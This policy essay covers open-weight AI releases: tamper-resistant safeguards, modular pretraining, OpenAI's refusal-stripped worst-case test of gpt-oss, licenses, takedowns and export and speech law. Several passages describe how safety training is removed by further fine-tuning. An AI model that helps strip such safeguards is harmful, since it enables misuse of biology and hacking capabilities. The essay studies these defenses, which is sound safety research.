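A developer can also let the model learn everything and then try to make its safeguards hard to remove. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that their method could withstand hundreds of steps of further training. But O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their own comparison because they cite two other studies in which it resisted further training poorly and made the model less fluent.

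Circuit breaking, tested as an alternative to filtering, disrupts a model's internal calculations when they concern a forbidden subject. Before anyone altered the models, it worked slightly better than filtering on ordinary multiple-choice questions. But it soon stopped working under further training, even on harmless text about other subjects, so a customer adapting the model for innocent reasons could weaken the safeguard by accident. The same harmless training did not change the filtered models' scores on the forbidden biology.

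Circuit breaking helped where filtering failed. Models with both protections often gave wrong answers about the restricted biology even when the researchers supplied the correct information. The combination gave the best overall results, though no set of defenses withstood every attack.

Casper and colleagues report that no method for making a model resist hostile training is known to have survived more than several hundred steps of it when people other than the method's inventors tested it. Methods that lasted longer usually damaged the model's general knowledge or fluency. They also question whether resisting even thousands of steps would be enough, since such an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. For now, a developer cannot rely on these methods alone to make a dangerous model safe to publish.

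### Putting risky knowledge in a removable part

Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. If a developer using filtering wanted to offer vetted laboratories a model with virology knowledge, but publish the weights of one without it, the developer would have to train two models, which is very expensive for large ones.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a cheaper way. The work came from the technology company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. Their method divides each layer of a model into a large core and several small modules, one for each risky subject:

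1. The developer labels the training text by subject.
2. General text trains the core. Sometimes a random module is switched on as well, so that the core learns to work with or without it.
3. Text about virology always trains the virology module, but changes the core only part of the time (half the time in the main experiment).
4. After training, the developer can delete the virology module and keep everything else.

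The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights. It learned from 16 billion tokens of general text, plus 160 million on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. The researchers compared it with an ordinary model trained on all the text, using this measure:

compute ratio = (training the ordinary model needs to match the tested model) ÷ (the ordinary model's full training)

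A ratio of 1 on virology means the tested model predicts virology text as well as the fully trained ordinary model. A ratio of 0.6 means it does only as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. The ratio should be near 1 for subjects the developer keeps and as low as possible for those it removes.

Deleting modules worked about as well as training separate filtered models, and producing five versions took a fifth as much training. Deletion worked better when the labels were incomplete, which matters because nobody can label trillions of words perfectly. With half the training text unlabeled, the average ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 for the modular model and 0.85 for the filtered ones. Filters let unlabeled virology through as ordinary text, while the modular model seems to store much of it in the virology module anyway.

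A developer can also keep or remove each module independently, so one training run with four modules gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. Before an open release, the developer would delete the risky modules so that nobody who downloads the model could switch them back on.

In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei mentioned this research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. But the work is at an early stage, and *Modular pretraining enables access control*, a summary by the researchers, says that Anthropic has not used the method in its production models. The largest model they tested had 5 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. Removal became more effective as the models grew, but the researchers do not know whether that would continue, or whether later training in following instructions would mix the knowledge together again.

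A ratio of 0.60 is also far from complete ignorance. Some of what helps a model predict virology text is general language and science, which the developer wants to keep, and the core learns some virology too. The test measured how well the model predicted text, not whether it could help anyone do harm. The researchers checked whether removed knowledge would return by training the model further on about half a million tokens per subject, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect a more determined attacker could recover part of it.

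### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing it

Since no safeguard is certain to last, a developer can assume that all of them will fail and measure the risk that remains. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined a misuser who had technical skill, specialized data and millions of dollars' worth of computing power but could not build such a model from scratch.

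The researchers took this role themselves by removing the refusals from the larger gpt-oss model and training it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They then compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model tested without its usual refusals, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In separate tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model. It was weaker than o3 at hacking.

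OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices enough additional help to create a known biological threat. The company concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to open models' biological abilities but would not substantially advance them, and this contributed to its decision to release the weights.

The researchers did not give the other open-weight models in the comparison the same extra training as gpt-oss. Those models might have improved too, which would have made the marginal risk of gpt-oss look even smaller. But OpenAI was judging its own product by its own standard, and a future misuser may have better methods than OpenAI had in 2025. The test was still much more informative than asking the unaltered model dangerous questions and counting its refusals.

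Few other developers seem to do this. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded families of language models from 2025, along with several image and video generators. Only gpt-oss came with results from such a test. Developers of six of the ten language-model families mentioned choosing training data for safety, and none of the developers mentioned training their model to resist alteration. Some may have taken precautions without reporting them.

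### What the 2026 framework would require

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published a framework that would make worst-case testing a normal step before a release. Developers would alter the model as a skilled person trying to misuse it might, give auditors full access to its weights and internal calculations, and estimate how long its safeguards would last. They would then place the model in one of three zones.

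| Zone | Condition | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have altered | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of harm |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with added protections | Release in stages, admit only vetted users, or offer hosted access while still assessing the model |
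| Red | The model crosses a "red line", for example in biological or cyber risk | Suspend or postpone the release |

To choose a zone, developers would consider what the model can do once modified, who might misuse it, where people will use it, and how well society can cope. A model may become acceptable only once DNA suppliers check their orders properly. Tse and colleagues want stricter limits for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

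The framework gives no formula for combining these judgments, and it allows developers with different attitudes to risk to reach different conclusions about the same model. It is also voluntary, unlike the tests that European law requires for some powerful models. Society's ability to cope is especially hard to judge for an open release, because the weights become available in well-protected and poorly protected countries on the same day.

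Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Because the model's refusals were easy to remove, the green-zone rule would justify publishing it in full only if it were acceptable without them.

Developers would also need better methods than they have now. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems:

| Area | Unsolved problems |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering can prevent; how to filter more languages, kinds of media and larger datasets; how dangerous abilities arise from training data, including harmless text |
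| Resistance to alteration | How to remove knowledge durably; how to change a model's specific beliefs without side effects; how to stop it from using harmful information that someone supplies |
| Testing altered models | How to build reliable standard tests; which alterations to include; how to find the strongest attacks and defenses without trying everything; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged release | Whether users can reconstruct parts of a model that the developer keeps on its own servers; how to make such divided models fast and cheap; whether special hardware or encryption can control access in practice |
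| Tracing models | How to mark weights so that the mark survives alteration; how to trace a model's origins on a large scale; how to prove how a developer trained it |

Developers could probably make progress on testing fairly soon, because OpenAI has already shown that a company can run a worst-case test before release. Durably removing knowledge from a model looks harder. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that post-training methods may never be able to remove some kinds of knowledge deeply enough.

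### Licenses that forbid certain uses

A developer can also try to limit misuse through a license, a contract that lets others use its work under certain conditions. *Beyond the Binary* explains that common open-source licenses such as MIT and Apache mainly cover copying and redistribution. A use-restricting license also forbids particular uses, such as large-scale surveillance or making fake media. Contractor and colleagues proposed such licenses for developers who want to share their work without allowing every use.

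Enforcing a license is up to the owner, who first has to find out that someone has broken its terms. The owner can then sue for breach of contract or intellectual property infringement, or go to arbitration if the contract provides for it, but this is slow and expensive.

Altered copies make license terms even harder to enforce. The license for Stable Diffusion requires anyone who passes on the model or a modified version to include the same restrictions. But Tse and colleagues report that people who upload altered models to sharing sites do not reliably include such terms. The next user may then download a copy without seeing the original conditions.

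These licenses are fairly common. Well-known examples include those for Stable Diffusion and the language models BLOOM and Llama 2. McDuff, Contractor and others counted about 40,000 software and model repositories that had adopted such licenses by the end of 2023. But a user who dislikes the restrictions can often choose a model without them, such as DeepSeek's R1, whose MIT license does not forbid any particular use.

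No developer appears to have enforced one of these clauses in a well-known court case against someone who misused an open model. Meta's license for its Llama models prohibited military use, but *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that people in China used them for military purposes anyway. An American company would have little chance of stopping such use with a lawsuit. The threat of a lawsuit is also unlikely to deter fraudsters who already risk prison.

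A license is more useful against an established company, which has lawyers, money and a reputation to protect. Terms about public business are also easier to enforce than terms about private behavior. Moonshot AI can probably find out which large companies sell access to Kimi K3, because those companies have to advertise, but it cannot see how someone uses a private copy.

Some open-source advocates reject use restrictions even when they dislike the forbidden uses. They believe "open source" includes the freedom to use software for any purpose, so a model with banned uses does not qualify. *Beyond the Binary* notes that some of them also object to treating such models as partly open, because they think this compromises the definition of openness.

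License restrictions also raise practical objections. A vague ban on "harmful" uses can leave honest users unsure what they may do, and a developer who combines several models may have to follow several lists of restrictions. The restrictions also give private companies more say over what is acceptable, while criminals ignore them. Contractor and colleagues reply that lawmakers often act slowly, and that a license lets developers set standards in the meantime. This is a reasonable argument for restricting businesses that want to obey the rules, but a license does not make a dangerous model safe to publish.

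## Condemnation, takedowns and other social penalties

Other researchers, websites and payment companies can penalize whoever is responsible for a release much faster than a lawsuit over its license can, because they only have to stop cooperating.

### How disapproval becomes a cost

Criticism matters most when the critics control something their target needs. Academics need coauthors, reviewers and jobs, so a bad reputation among colleagues can damage a career. Companies need skilled staff. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report that about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition in 2018 against Project Maven, a computer-vision project for the American military. Google then decided not to renew the contract.

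A website that hosts a model can delete it or restrict who can download it. Payment companies can threaten the income of any site that charges its users, even though they don't control the files. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) maps the services behind AI-generated sexual images made without consent. It includes payment processors because they let people earn money from making and distributing these images.

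### Joseph Redmon leaves computer vision

Redmon created YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a 2016 system that detects objects in images in real time. In February 2020 he announced on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer-vision research. In a post quoted in The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits*, he wrote that he had loved the work, "but the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ..."

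*YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (Synced, 2020) reports that Redmon announced his decision to stop computer vision research during a discussion of the new impact statements at NeurIPS. In a comment relayed in *Four short links* (Torkington, 2020), he argued that almost no face-recognition work would get published if researchers took such statements seriously.

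Redmon gave up the research voluntarily, and nobody had punished him. Although he was respected, his refusal to continue apparently did not slow this line of work. Two months later other developers released YOLOv4, which Synced's *YOLO Is Back! Version 4 Boasts Improved Speed and Accuracy* (2020) describes as twice as fast as a rival system of comparable performance. Wikipedia's *You Only Look Once* lists versions up to YOLOv12 by 2025. Redmon had published his earlier work, so his successors could build on it without him. Some colleagues sympathized with his decision, but others thought the field needed researchers like him to stay.

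### A paper on predicting criminality from faces

In early May 2020, Harrisburg University announced that two professors and a graduate student had developed software that could predict from a photograph whether someone would be a criminal. The announcement, quoted by Predictive Analytics World, claimed "80 percent accuracy and with no racial bias" and named Springer Nature as the publisher.

On June 23, more than 1,000 researchers and other scholars published an open letter against the paper. They argued that nobody could predict criminality without racial bias, because racially skewed policing affects who counts as a criminal in the data. Vice reports that they wanted Springer to withdraw the paper, condemn such methods and promise not to publish similar studies. The letter had over 2,200 signatures when International Business Times covered it.

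Springer confirmed that it would not publish the paper, and the university deleted its announcement. In a statement added to MIT Technology Review's *AI researchers say scientific publishers help perpetuate racist algorithms* (2020), Springer said that the series editor had rejected the paper on June 16 and told its authors on June 22, the day before the letter appeared. These dates make it doubtful that the letter caused the rejection. Earlier criticism may have influenced the editor, since the university had announced the paper more than a month before, but the public record doesn't show whether it did.

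The organizers were concerned with more than this one paper, which Coalition for Critical Technology's *Who We Are* describes as one example of a growing trend. Researchers had already condemned a similar paper in 2017, and another, by Hashemi and Hall, appeared in the *Journal of Big Data* in 2020. Hashemi and Hall later withdrew theirs, but their retraction notice gives the procedural reason that they had not asked their ethics committee for approval before using people's biometric data.

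Other critics answered this research on scientific grounds. *The “Criminality From Face” Illusion* (2020) argues that the promising results came from badly designed experiments and that any attempt to build such a system must fail. A refutation gives editors a reason to reject later papers that make similar claims, which a campaign against one paper does not. But it is only effective against false claims, and most of the dangerous models discussed so far are dangerous because they work.

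### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber and the chief technology officer of DeepJudge, published a language model called GPT-4chan. He had trained it on more than three million threads from "Politically Incorrect", a 4chan message board known for racist and sexist abuse. He had also used the model to run bots that posted on that board without disclosing that they were bots. The Gradient reports that they wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days. Kilcher published the trained model and the code for running it, but not the code for the bots.

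Many of the objections to GPT-4chan appeared on its Hugging Face page. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion opened by a user called KCramer, several people accepted that researchers might train and test such a model but objected to the mass posting. A doctor and safety researcher suggested that applicants should have to describe their research before getting access, as they do for some medical datasets. Kilcher made an argument about marginal risk, asking for a concrete example of harm that the model's availability had caused and that GPT-2 or a similar free model could not cause. One commenter replied that GPT-4chan was exceptionally prone to producing abusive text and that anyone who downloaded it could generate such text in bulk.

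Hugging Face changed its position within days. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the posting "pretty bad and inappropriate", but the company at first kept the model available. The page carried clear warnings, and Delangue thought the model could help researchers study toxic text and the weaknesses of existing tests. After more complaints, Hugging Face rushed out a feature that put conditions on downloads. Fortune (2022) reports that people downloaded the model more than 1,000 times before the company blocked it.

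The company's final decision was to block the model indefinitely, because it knew of no license or access check that would limit the model to research. It explained this in *Conditions for availability*, a discussion Kilcher opened to ask how he could get the model restored. It also acknowledged that Kilcher had contacted the company a few weeks before the release, and that it should have asked him to wait.

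Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University also organized a public statement against Kilcher. By July 5, 360 people had signed it, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and researchers from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories granted that someone could have good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it, but they condemned Kilcher for deploying the bots deceptively and wrote that his actions "deserve censure".

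Copies of the model survived, and users linked to those on the Internet Archive in the same discussions. Hugging Face could only tell Kilcher not to link to them from the model's page. Vee (2022) points out in *Automated Trolling* that anyone with a little technical knowledge could use such a copy to produce more abuse. The dispute probably had more effect on Hugging Face, which now had a way to restrict other models.

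### Microsoft withdraws VibeVoice

On August 25, 2025, Microsoft published VibeVoice-TTS, a model that turns a script into as much as 90 minutes of speech with up to four voices. Eleven days later, it removed the code. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) explains that the company had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but gives no details.

In an earlier notice, preserved in someone else's copy of the project, Microsoft (2025) said it had disabled the project "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible." The current notice omits this condition, which no developer could promise to meet for a model people had already downloaded.

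Volunteers had already saved the material. According to *vibevoice-models*, a community collection, someone uploaded a copy of the largest model on September 4, a day before the withdrawal, and another group preserved the missing code. VibeVoice's license allowed both. *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)* offers the large model from a non-Microsoft account. Its page prohibits imitating a real person's voice without consent but supplies the few lines of code needed to clone a voice from a recording.

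Microsoft still links to the weights of the smaller VibeVoice speech model. Removing the code did not hurt the project's academic standing, and ICLR accepted the paper for an oral presentation in 2026. Microsoft released other VibeVoice models within months, including a speech-to-text system. The removal let the company distance itself from the misuse but did little to stop people determined to continue it.

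### Civitai loses its card processor

Civitai, the image-model site that Hawkins and colleagues studied, did not consistently enforce its ban on sexual deepfakes of real people. The site also let users offer payment for content they wanted. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, examined 4,847 such requests from October 2023 to January 2025. They found 323 for depictions of real people, 24 of which included example images that Civitai had rated as adult content.

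Payment companies got a much stronger response in the spring of 2025. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that, under pressure from them, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped people from earning money with depictions of real people, and made those depictions harder to find. Even so, the site announced on May 20 that its card processor would stop serving it on May 23. An update to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) adds that the processor left a day early, without warning.

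That same day, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image depicting a real person, whether sexual or not. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) calls this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners." The site also attributed the ban partly to new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. But the payment companies' deadline explains why Civitai had to act within a week.

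Users began saving the models before the ban took effect. They organized on the chat service Discord and moved more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Others moved to Tensor.Art, a similar site, which announced its own restrictions that July, also because of payment processors.

The re-uploaded models amount to about 15% of the roughly 34,000 celebrity variants on Civitai at the end of 2024, so the ban may have made most of them harder to find. But the archivists may have saved the most popular ones, and other collections exist.

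Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, found a website that archives Civitai's content to get around its moderation, but they argue that obstacles reduce harm even when some people overcome them. They compare two image generators from 2022. OpenAI offered DALL-E 2 only through hosted access, with filters on its training data, requests and output, and Kamachee and colleagues know of no successful large-scale use of it to make sexual images of particular people. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion with a filter that users could easily switch off, and altered versions became common tools for making such images. This comparison supports building in obstacles before release more than it supports takedowns, which come after people have downloaded the model. Nobody seems to have measured whether Civitai's ban reduced the number of victims.

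In October 2025, Civitai relaunched Civitai Green as a separate site for non-sexual material, which let it take card payments there without giving up adult content on its main site. It described the main site as staying "freedom-first" (Civitai, 2025).

### When penalties work

A social penalty might be effective when the author is identifiable, the harm is plain, a host or payment company can act, and the condemned work has few substitutes. The table applies these four conditions to the five cases.

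| Case | Identifiable author | Plain harm | Organization able to act | Few substitutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redmon's exit | Yes | Partly: YOLO also had many good uses | None | No | Others continued the work |
| Criminality paper | Yes | Yes, according to its critics | Publisher | No: similar papers existed | Publisher rejected it |
| GPT-4chan | Yes | Yes for the posting, disputed for the model | Hugging Face | No: copies spread within days | Host blocked it, copies survived |
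| VibeVoice | Yes | Unclear: Microsoft gave no details | Microsoft | No: the license allowed copies | Microsoft removed the code, copies survived |
| Civitai | The site, but often not the uploaders | Yes for sexual images | Card processor | No: other sites took the models | Site banned the models, thousands reappeared |

Takedowns seem to depend mostly on whether an organization is able to act, and less on whether the author can be identified. In every case where something was taken down, one organization controlled its publication, the files or the money. Kilcher was easy to identify, but his model stayed available elsewhere, while the payment companies removed thousands of models from Civitai without knowing who had made them.

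The organization is easier to persuade when the harm is obvious. Hugging Face hesitated over GPT-4chan because it saw some research value in the model. A takedown achieves more when there are few substitutes for what is removed, which was not true in any of the five cases.

Timing may matter as much as any of these conditions. The criminality paper was the only work stopped before publication and the only one with no known public copies. The other works had already been published, so people could save or build on them.

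Five well-known disputes are too few to prove any of this. They also leave out cases where people decided not to publish because they feared the reaction. Those cases would be the greatest successes of social penalties, but they rarely become public.

### Why general-purpose models are harder to stigmatize

A general-purpose model such as Kimi K3 has an identifiable developer but meets the other conditions poorly. People who condemn its release also have to condemn its good uses, and many respectable organizations will defend it, as more than 270 did in the July 2026 open letter.

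Even a model with a narrower purpose can be hard to condemn as a whole. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and the archive of its content for variants of ten popular open-weight video models. Wan 2.x, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 62% of the adult-content results and 41% of the ordinary results. A host that removed every version of Wan 2.x would remove a tool that many people use innocently.

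Payment companies have little power over a free download. They could threaten the developer's paid service, but that would hurt its honest customers without affecting the copies people run themselves. Hugging Face could delete the weights, but a large developer can distribute them from its own website, and several other developers offer similarly capable models.

Social penalties are more promising against models altered for an obviously harmful purpose. A host can remove a variant trained to generate nude images of a named classmate and leave the original image model available. Language models altered to remove refusals are a harder case, because security teams sometimes need a model that does not block their work, as Hugging Face did after its own break-in.

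A developer's employees may also have more influence over a general-purpose model than outsiders do, because the developer needs its employees before the release. But the Google petition succeeded against one military contract, and getting a company's staff to oppose its main product would be much harder.

### Whether researchers agree on what to punish

Social penalties require enough people to disapprove of the same thing. In September and October 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Of the 3,030 invited, 524 (17%) answered at least some of the questions.

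In the survey, 59% of respondents agreed (20% strongly and 39% somewhat) that research institutions, including companies and universities, "should practice pre-publication review" for work that might cause harm. The survey described this as a strong norm or policy of seriously discussing the ethics of publishing.

The same researchers strongly favored sharing ideas. Each saw three of seven parts of a research project and chose how openly researchers should share them. While 84% thought researchers must always share a general description of the methods, only 22% thought so about the trained model. Most researchers in 2019 would therefore probably have accepted a colleague's decision to withhold weights. But their support for a discussion before publication doesn't mean they would have supported punishing colleagues who published.

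Respondents were more willing to act against some military work. If their own organization decided to work on weapons that kill without human control, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. These are predictions about their own behavior, and people often find it easier to say they would resign than to do it.

The American public trusted the military with AI more than researchers did. In a 2018 survey, 2,000 American adults rated their trust in the US military to develop or manage AI in the public interest at an average of 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 3. Researchers working in the United States gave it 0.73. A project that researchers condemn may therefore be quite acceptable to the public.

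Researchers answered these surveys before GPT-3, before anyone could download a strong image generator, and before the dispute over Chinese open-weight models. Only 17% of those invited took part, and respondents were more likely than nonrespondents to work at universities. We cannot infer from the results how researchers today would judge a particular release.

### The case against stigma

Social penalties often lack the protections of a fair trial, such as a hearing for the accused or a requirement that the punishment fit the offense. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* called it "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" to circulate a condemnation of Kilcher, an independent researcher. The 360 signatories included senior people at some of the most powerful AI companies. But Kilcher was responsible for thousands of posts, and the signatories argued openly under their own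 names. Critics of the criminality paper were in a weaker position in one respect, because Harrisburg University and a coauthor refused to give MIT Technology Review a copy, so many of the signatories had probably never read it.

Payment companies can be even less fair, since they do not have to publish their reasons. 404 Media reports that Stripe, a payment processor that prohibits adult services, cut off WishTender, a gift-list site popular with sex workers. WishTender did not allow nudity, while Stripe was processing payments for Civitai. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* criticizes similar pressure on Itch.io, a website for independent games, but accepts that the Civitai models had hurt real people. Civitai's final ban covered even innocent pictures of public figures, although a simple rule is easier to enforce than one that requires moderators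 to judge each image.

Stigma can also punish candor. Kilcher published warnings with the model and contacted Hugging Face in advance. Someone who ran the same bots and told nobody would probably have escaped condemnation. Microsoft's explanation was too vague for other developers to learn how people had misused VibeVoice. The company may have had several reasons for that, but a developer that expects blame for every misuse it admits has good reason to admit as little as possible. Even caution can draw mockery, as it did when OpenAI withheld GPT-2.

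A penalty may also drive work out of sight. After Civitai's ban, some models moved to places where victims and researchers may find them harder to track. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) warns that they can persist in "obscured or fragmented forms". This drawback does not always outweigh the benefit of a ban. A teenager who might have found a model on a popular site may not bother to search for a private archive, and Commey's model suggests that restrictions affect such opportunists most.

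Finally, disapproval can depend more on public attention than on harm. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon all ended or suspended face-recognition products in the same week of June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd by police, although the technology had not become more dangerous. MIT Technology Review also credits two years of work by researchers and activists, so the protests may have made the companies act on evidence they already had. Civitai is a clearer example. People were requesting explicit deepfakes there long before the payment companies forced a ban, and 404 Media had reported repeatedly on how people used the site.

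Hosts could avoid some of this unfairness by publishing their rules, giving the author a chance to respond and explaining each removal. In the GPT-4chan dispute, Hugging Face talked to Kilcher, gave its reasons and left the discussion online, although it had no settled rule when the complaints began. This process takes time, and a model can spread widely in a few days, so a host could suspend downloads while it decides. That would limit the number of copies without treating the author as guilty.

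## Laws that restrict or protect open publication

A government can forbid a release and imprison anyone who ignores the ban, while a website or payment company can only stop dealing with the publisher. A government can also protect publication, as the United States does for most published research. Lawmakers can act at four points, and at most of them a law has less effect once people have downloaded copies.

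| Point | What a government can do | Effect once copies are public |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Require safety tests or a license | None on existing copies, though test results can still warn defenders |
| At release | Ban publication, or require an export license for it | Reaches only later versions |
| Hosting | Make websites remove a model and cloud companies refuse to run it | Partial: private copies survive but are harder to find and run |
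| Use | Punish fraud, hacking or other harm done with the model | Still applies, but the police have to find the user |

### Export control and the exemption for published work

Export controls restrict what people may send to other countries without a license. The American Export Administration Regulations cover software and technical knowledge as well as goods. They can apply even to a meeting inside the United States, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign national there counts as an export to that person's home country.

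A researcher who posts a paper online still needs no license. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), exempts unclassified technology and software that someone has made public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website, putting it in a public library or handing it out at an open conference is enough. Authors may also send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign coauthors and reviewers if they intend to publish it. The text does not mention AI, but it seems to cover open-weight models as well as papers.

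The condition about restrictions could discourage caution. A laboratory would be exempt if it posted its weights publicly, but not if it sent them only to fifty vetted researchers who promised not to share them. This matters little today because the government enforces no specific control on model weights, but it would matter if such a control returned.

The exemption has two exceptions. Some published encryption software stays under the export rules unless it meets extra conditions. A file posted online also stays under the rules if a 3D printer or similar machine can use it directly to make a gun or its frame, though an article about the same gun is still exempt. The government could write a similar exception for model weights, since a computer can run them without further engineering.

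The US government has also tried to control some AI models without restricting open publication. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) describes a rule from the last days of the Biden administration that covered the weights of certain advanced closed models. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the rule exempted open-weight models because nobody can contain a model's distribution after publication. According to the National Law Review, a company could compare its closed model with published ones to see whether the rule applied. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

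The June 2026 order that cut foreign nationals off from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also relied on the export regulations. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls it the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying the company now needed a license. Such letters take effect immediately and require no public consultation.

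The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a person using a hosted model receives only its replies, not its weights. The Commerce Department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The department could answer that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, but it has not used similar reasoning to control ordinary compiled programs, which people can also reverse-engineer with effort. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

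Rozenshtein considers weights the best fit for export control because they are the technology itself. But the exemption for published technology removes them from the rules once they are published, when nobody can recall them. The Commerce Department might try to send a similar letter to a developer about to publish, but it would then have to defend the order against a constitutional free speech challenge.

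### Whether weights count as speech

The First Amendment to the American constitution bars the government from restricting freedom of speech. Judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints, orders that forbid publication in advance. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but gave up the case after a newspaper published similar information.

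Research papers have the best protection under this principle. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that a system for classifying AI research as secret would be a classic prior restraint. The government could still defend the system in court, but would need an unusually strong reason.

Courts disagree about how the First Amendment applies to computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about publishing encryption programs, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled that the First Amendment covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The government can still regulate code, and judges can consider what a program does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

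The Third Circuit took a narrower view in February 2026, in a case about files for printing guns. New Jersey had made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who was not a licensed gun manufacturer, and the company Defense Distributed sued. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) held for the court that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The company's files ranged from written instructions to designs that a printer could use directly, and the company did not sufficiently explain in its complaint what they expressed. The court therefore dismissed the case without deciding whether any particular file was speech.

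*Is Code Protected Speech?* describes the ruling as creating a five-factor test for such questions. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) says the ruling has some benefit for technology companies because the court accepted that code can be speech, but that they will have to persuade judges that their own code is expressive.

In August the company's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Blackman and Flores (2026) argue that the files communicate technical, artistic and political information and do nothing until someone adds a printer, materials and judgment. They want judges to follow the Sixth Circuit, which considered what code does only after accepting that it is speech. If the Supreme Court agreed, the government would have to justify more of its restrictions on code.

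Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly control what a machine does. Mark and Scher likewise think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An article in Lawfare disagrees, arguing that a language model is a model of human expression and so should have the strongest protection, though it concedes that this is contestable.

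The case against First Amendment protection seems stronger for weights, because nobody can read an argument or a method in billions of numbers without running experiments on them. But researchers do run those experiments, and a ban on publishing weights would restrict what they can study and write about. Even Mark and Scher describe limits on open release as a kind of prior restraint, so a government could not safely assume that judges would ignore the First Amendment.

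Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, proposes building speech protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. One model is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case in which the U.S. Supreme Court required a quick decision, prompt review by a judge, and proof from the censor that the film was unprotected. A similar rule for AI would let officials stop a dangerous release for a few weeks, but not delay one indefinitely by leaving an application unanswered.

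### The threats against Chinese models after Kimi K3

American officials came closest to restricting open-weight models in July 2026, but they mostly accused Chinese developers of theft. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, alleged on July 22 that the company had trained the model by distilling Claude Fable and had used American chips it was not allowed to have. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that sanctions were "on the table" for Chinese companies whose distillation amounted to stealing intellectual property.

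A Moonshot executive had already denied the distillation charge and credited the company's own design. Several researchers doubted that Moonshot had enough time between Fable 5's public launch and K3's completion to distill on the alleged scale. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that there was no evidence Moonshot had trained K3 on Anthropic's strongest model, Mythos.

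Nearly 200 startups wrote to President Trump on July 22 to oppose a ban, arguing that it would raise their costs and strengthen a few large American companies. The letter led by NVIDIA and Microsoft followed two days later. On July 27, while officials were still considering their options, Moonshot published K3's weights. Any later measure could restrict companies that host the model, but not the copies people had already downloaded.

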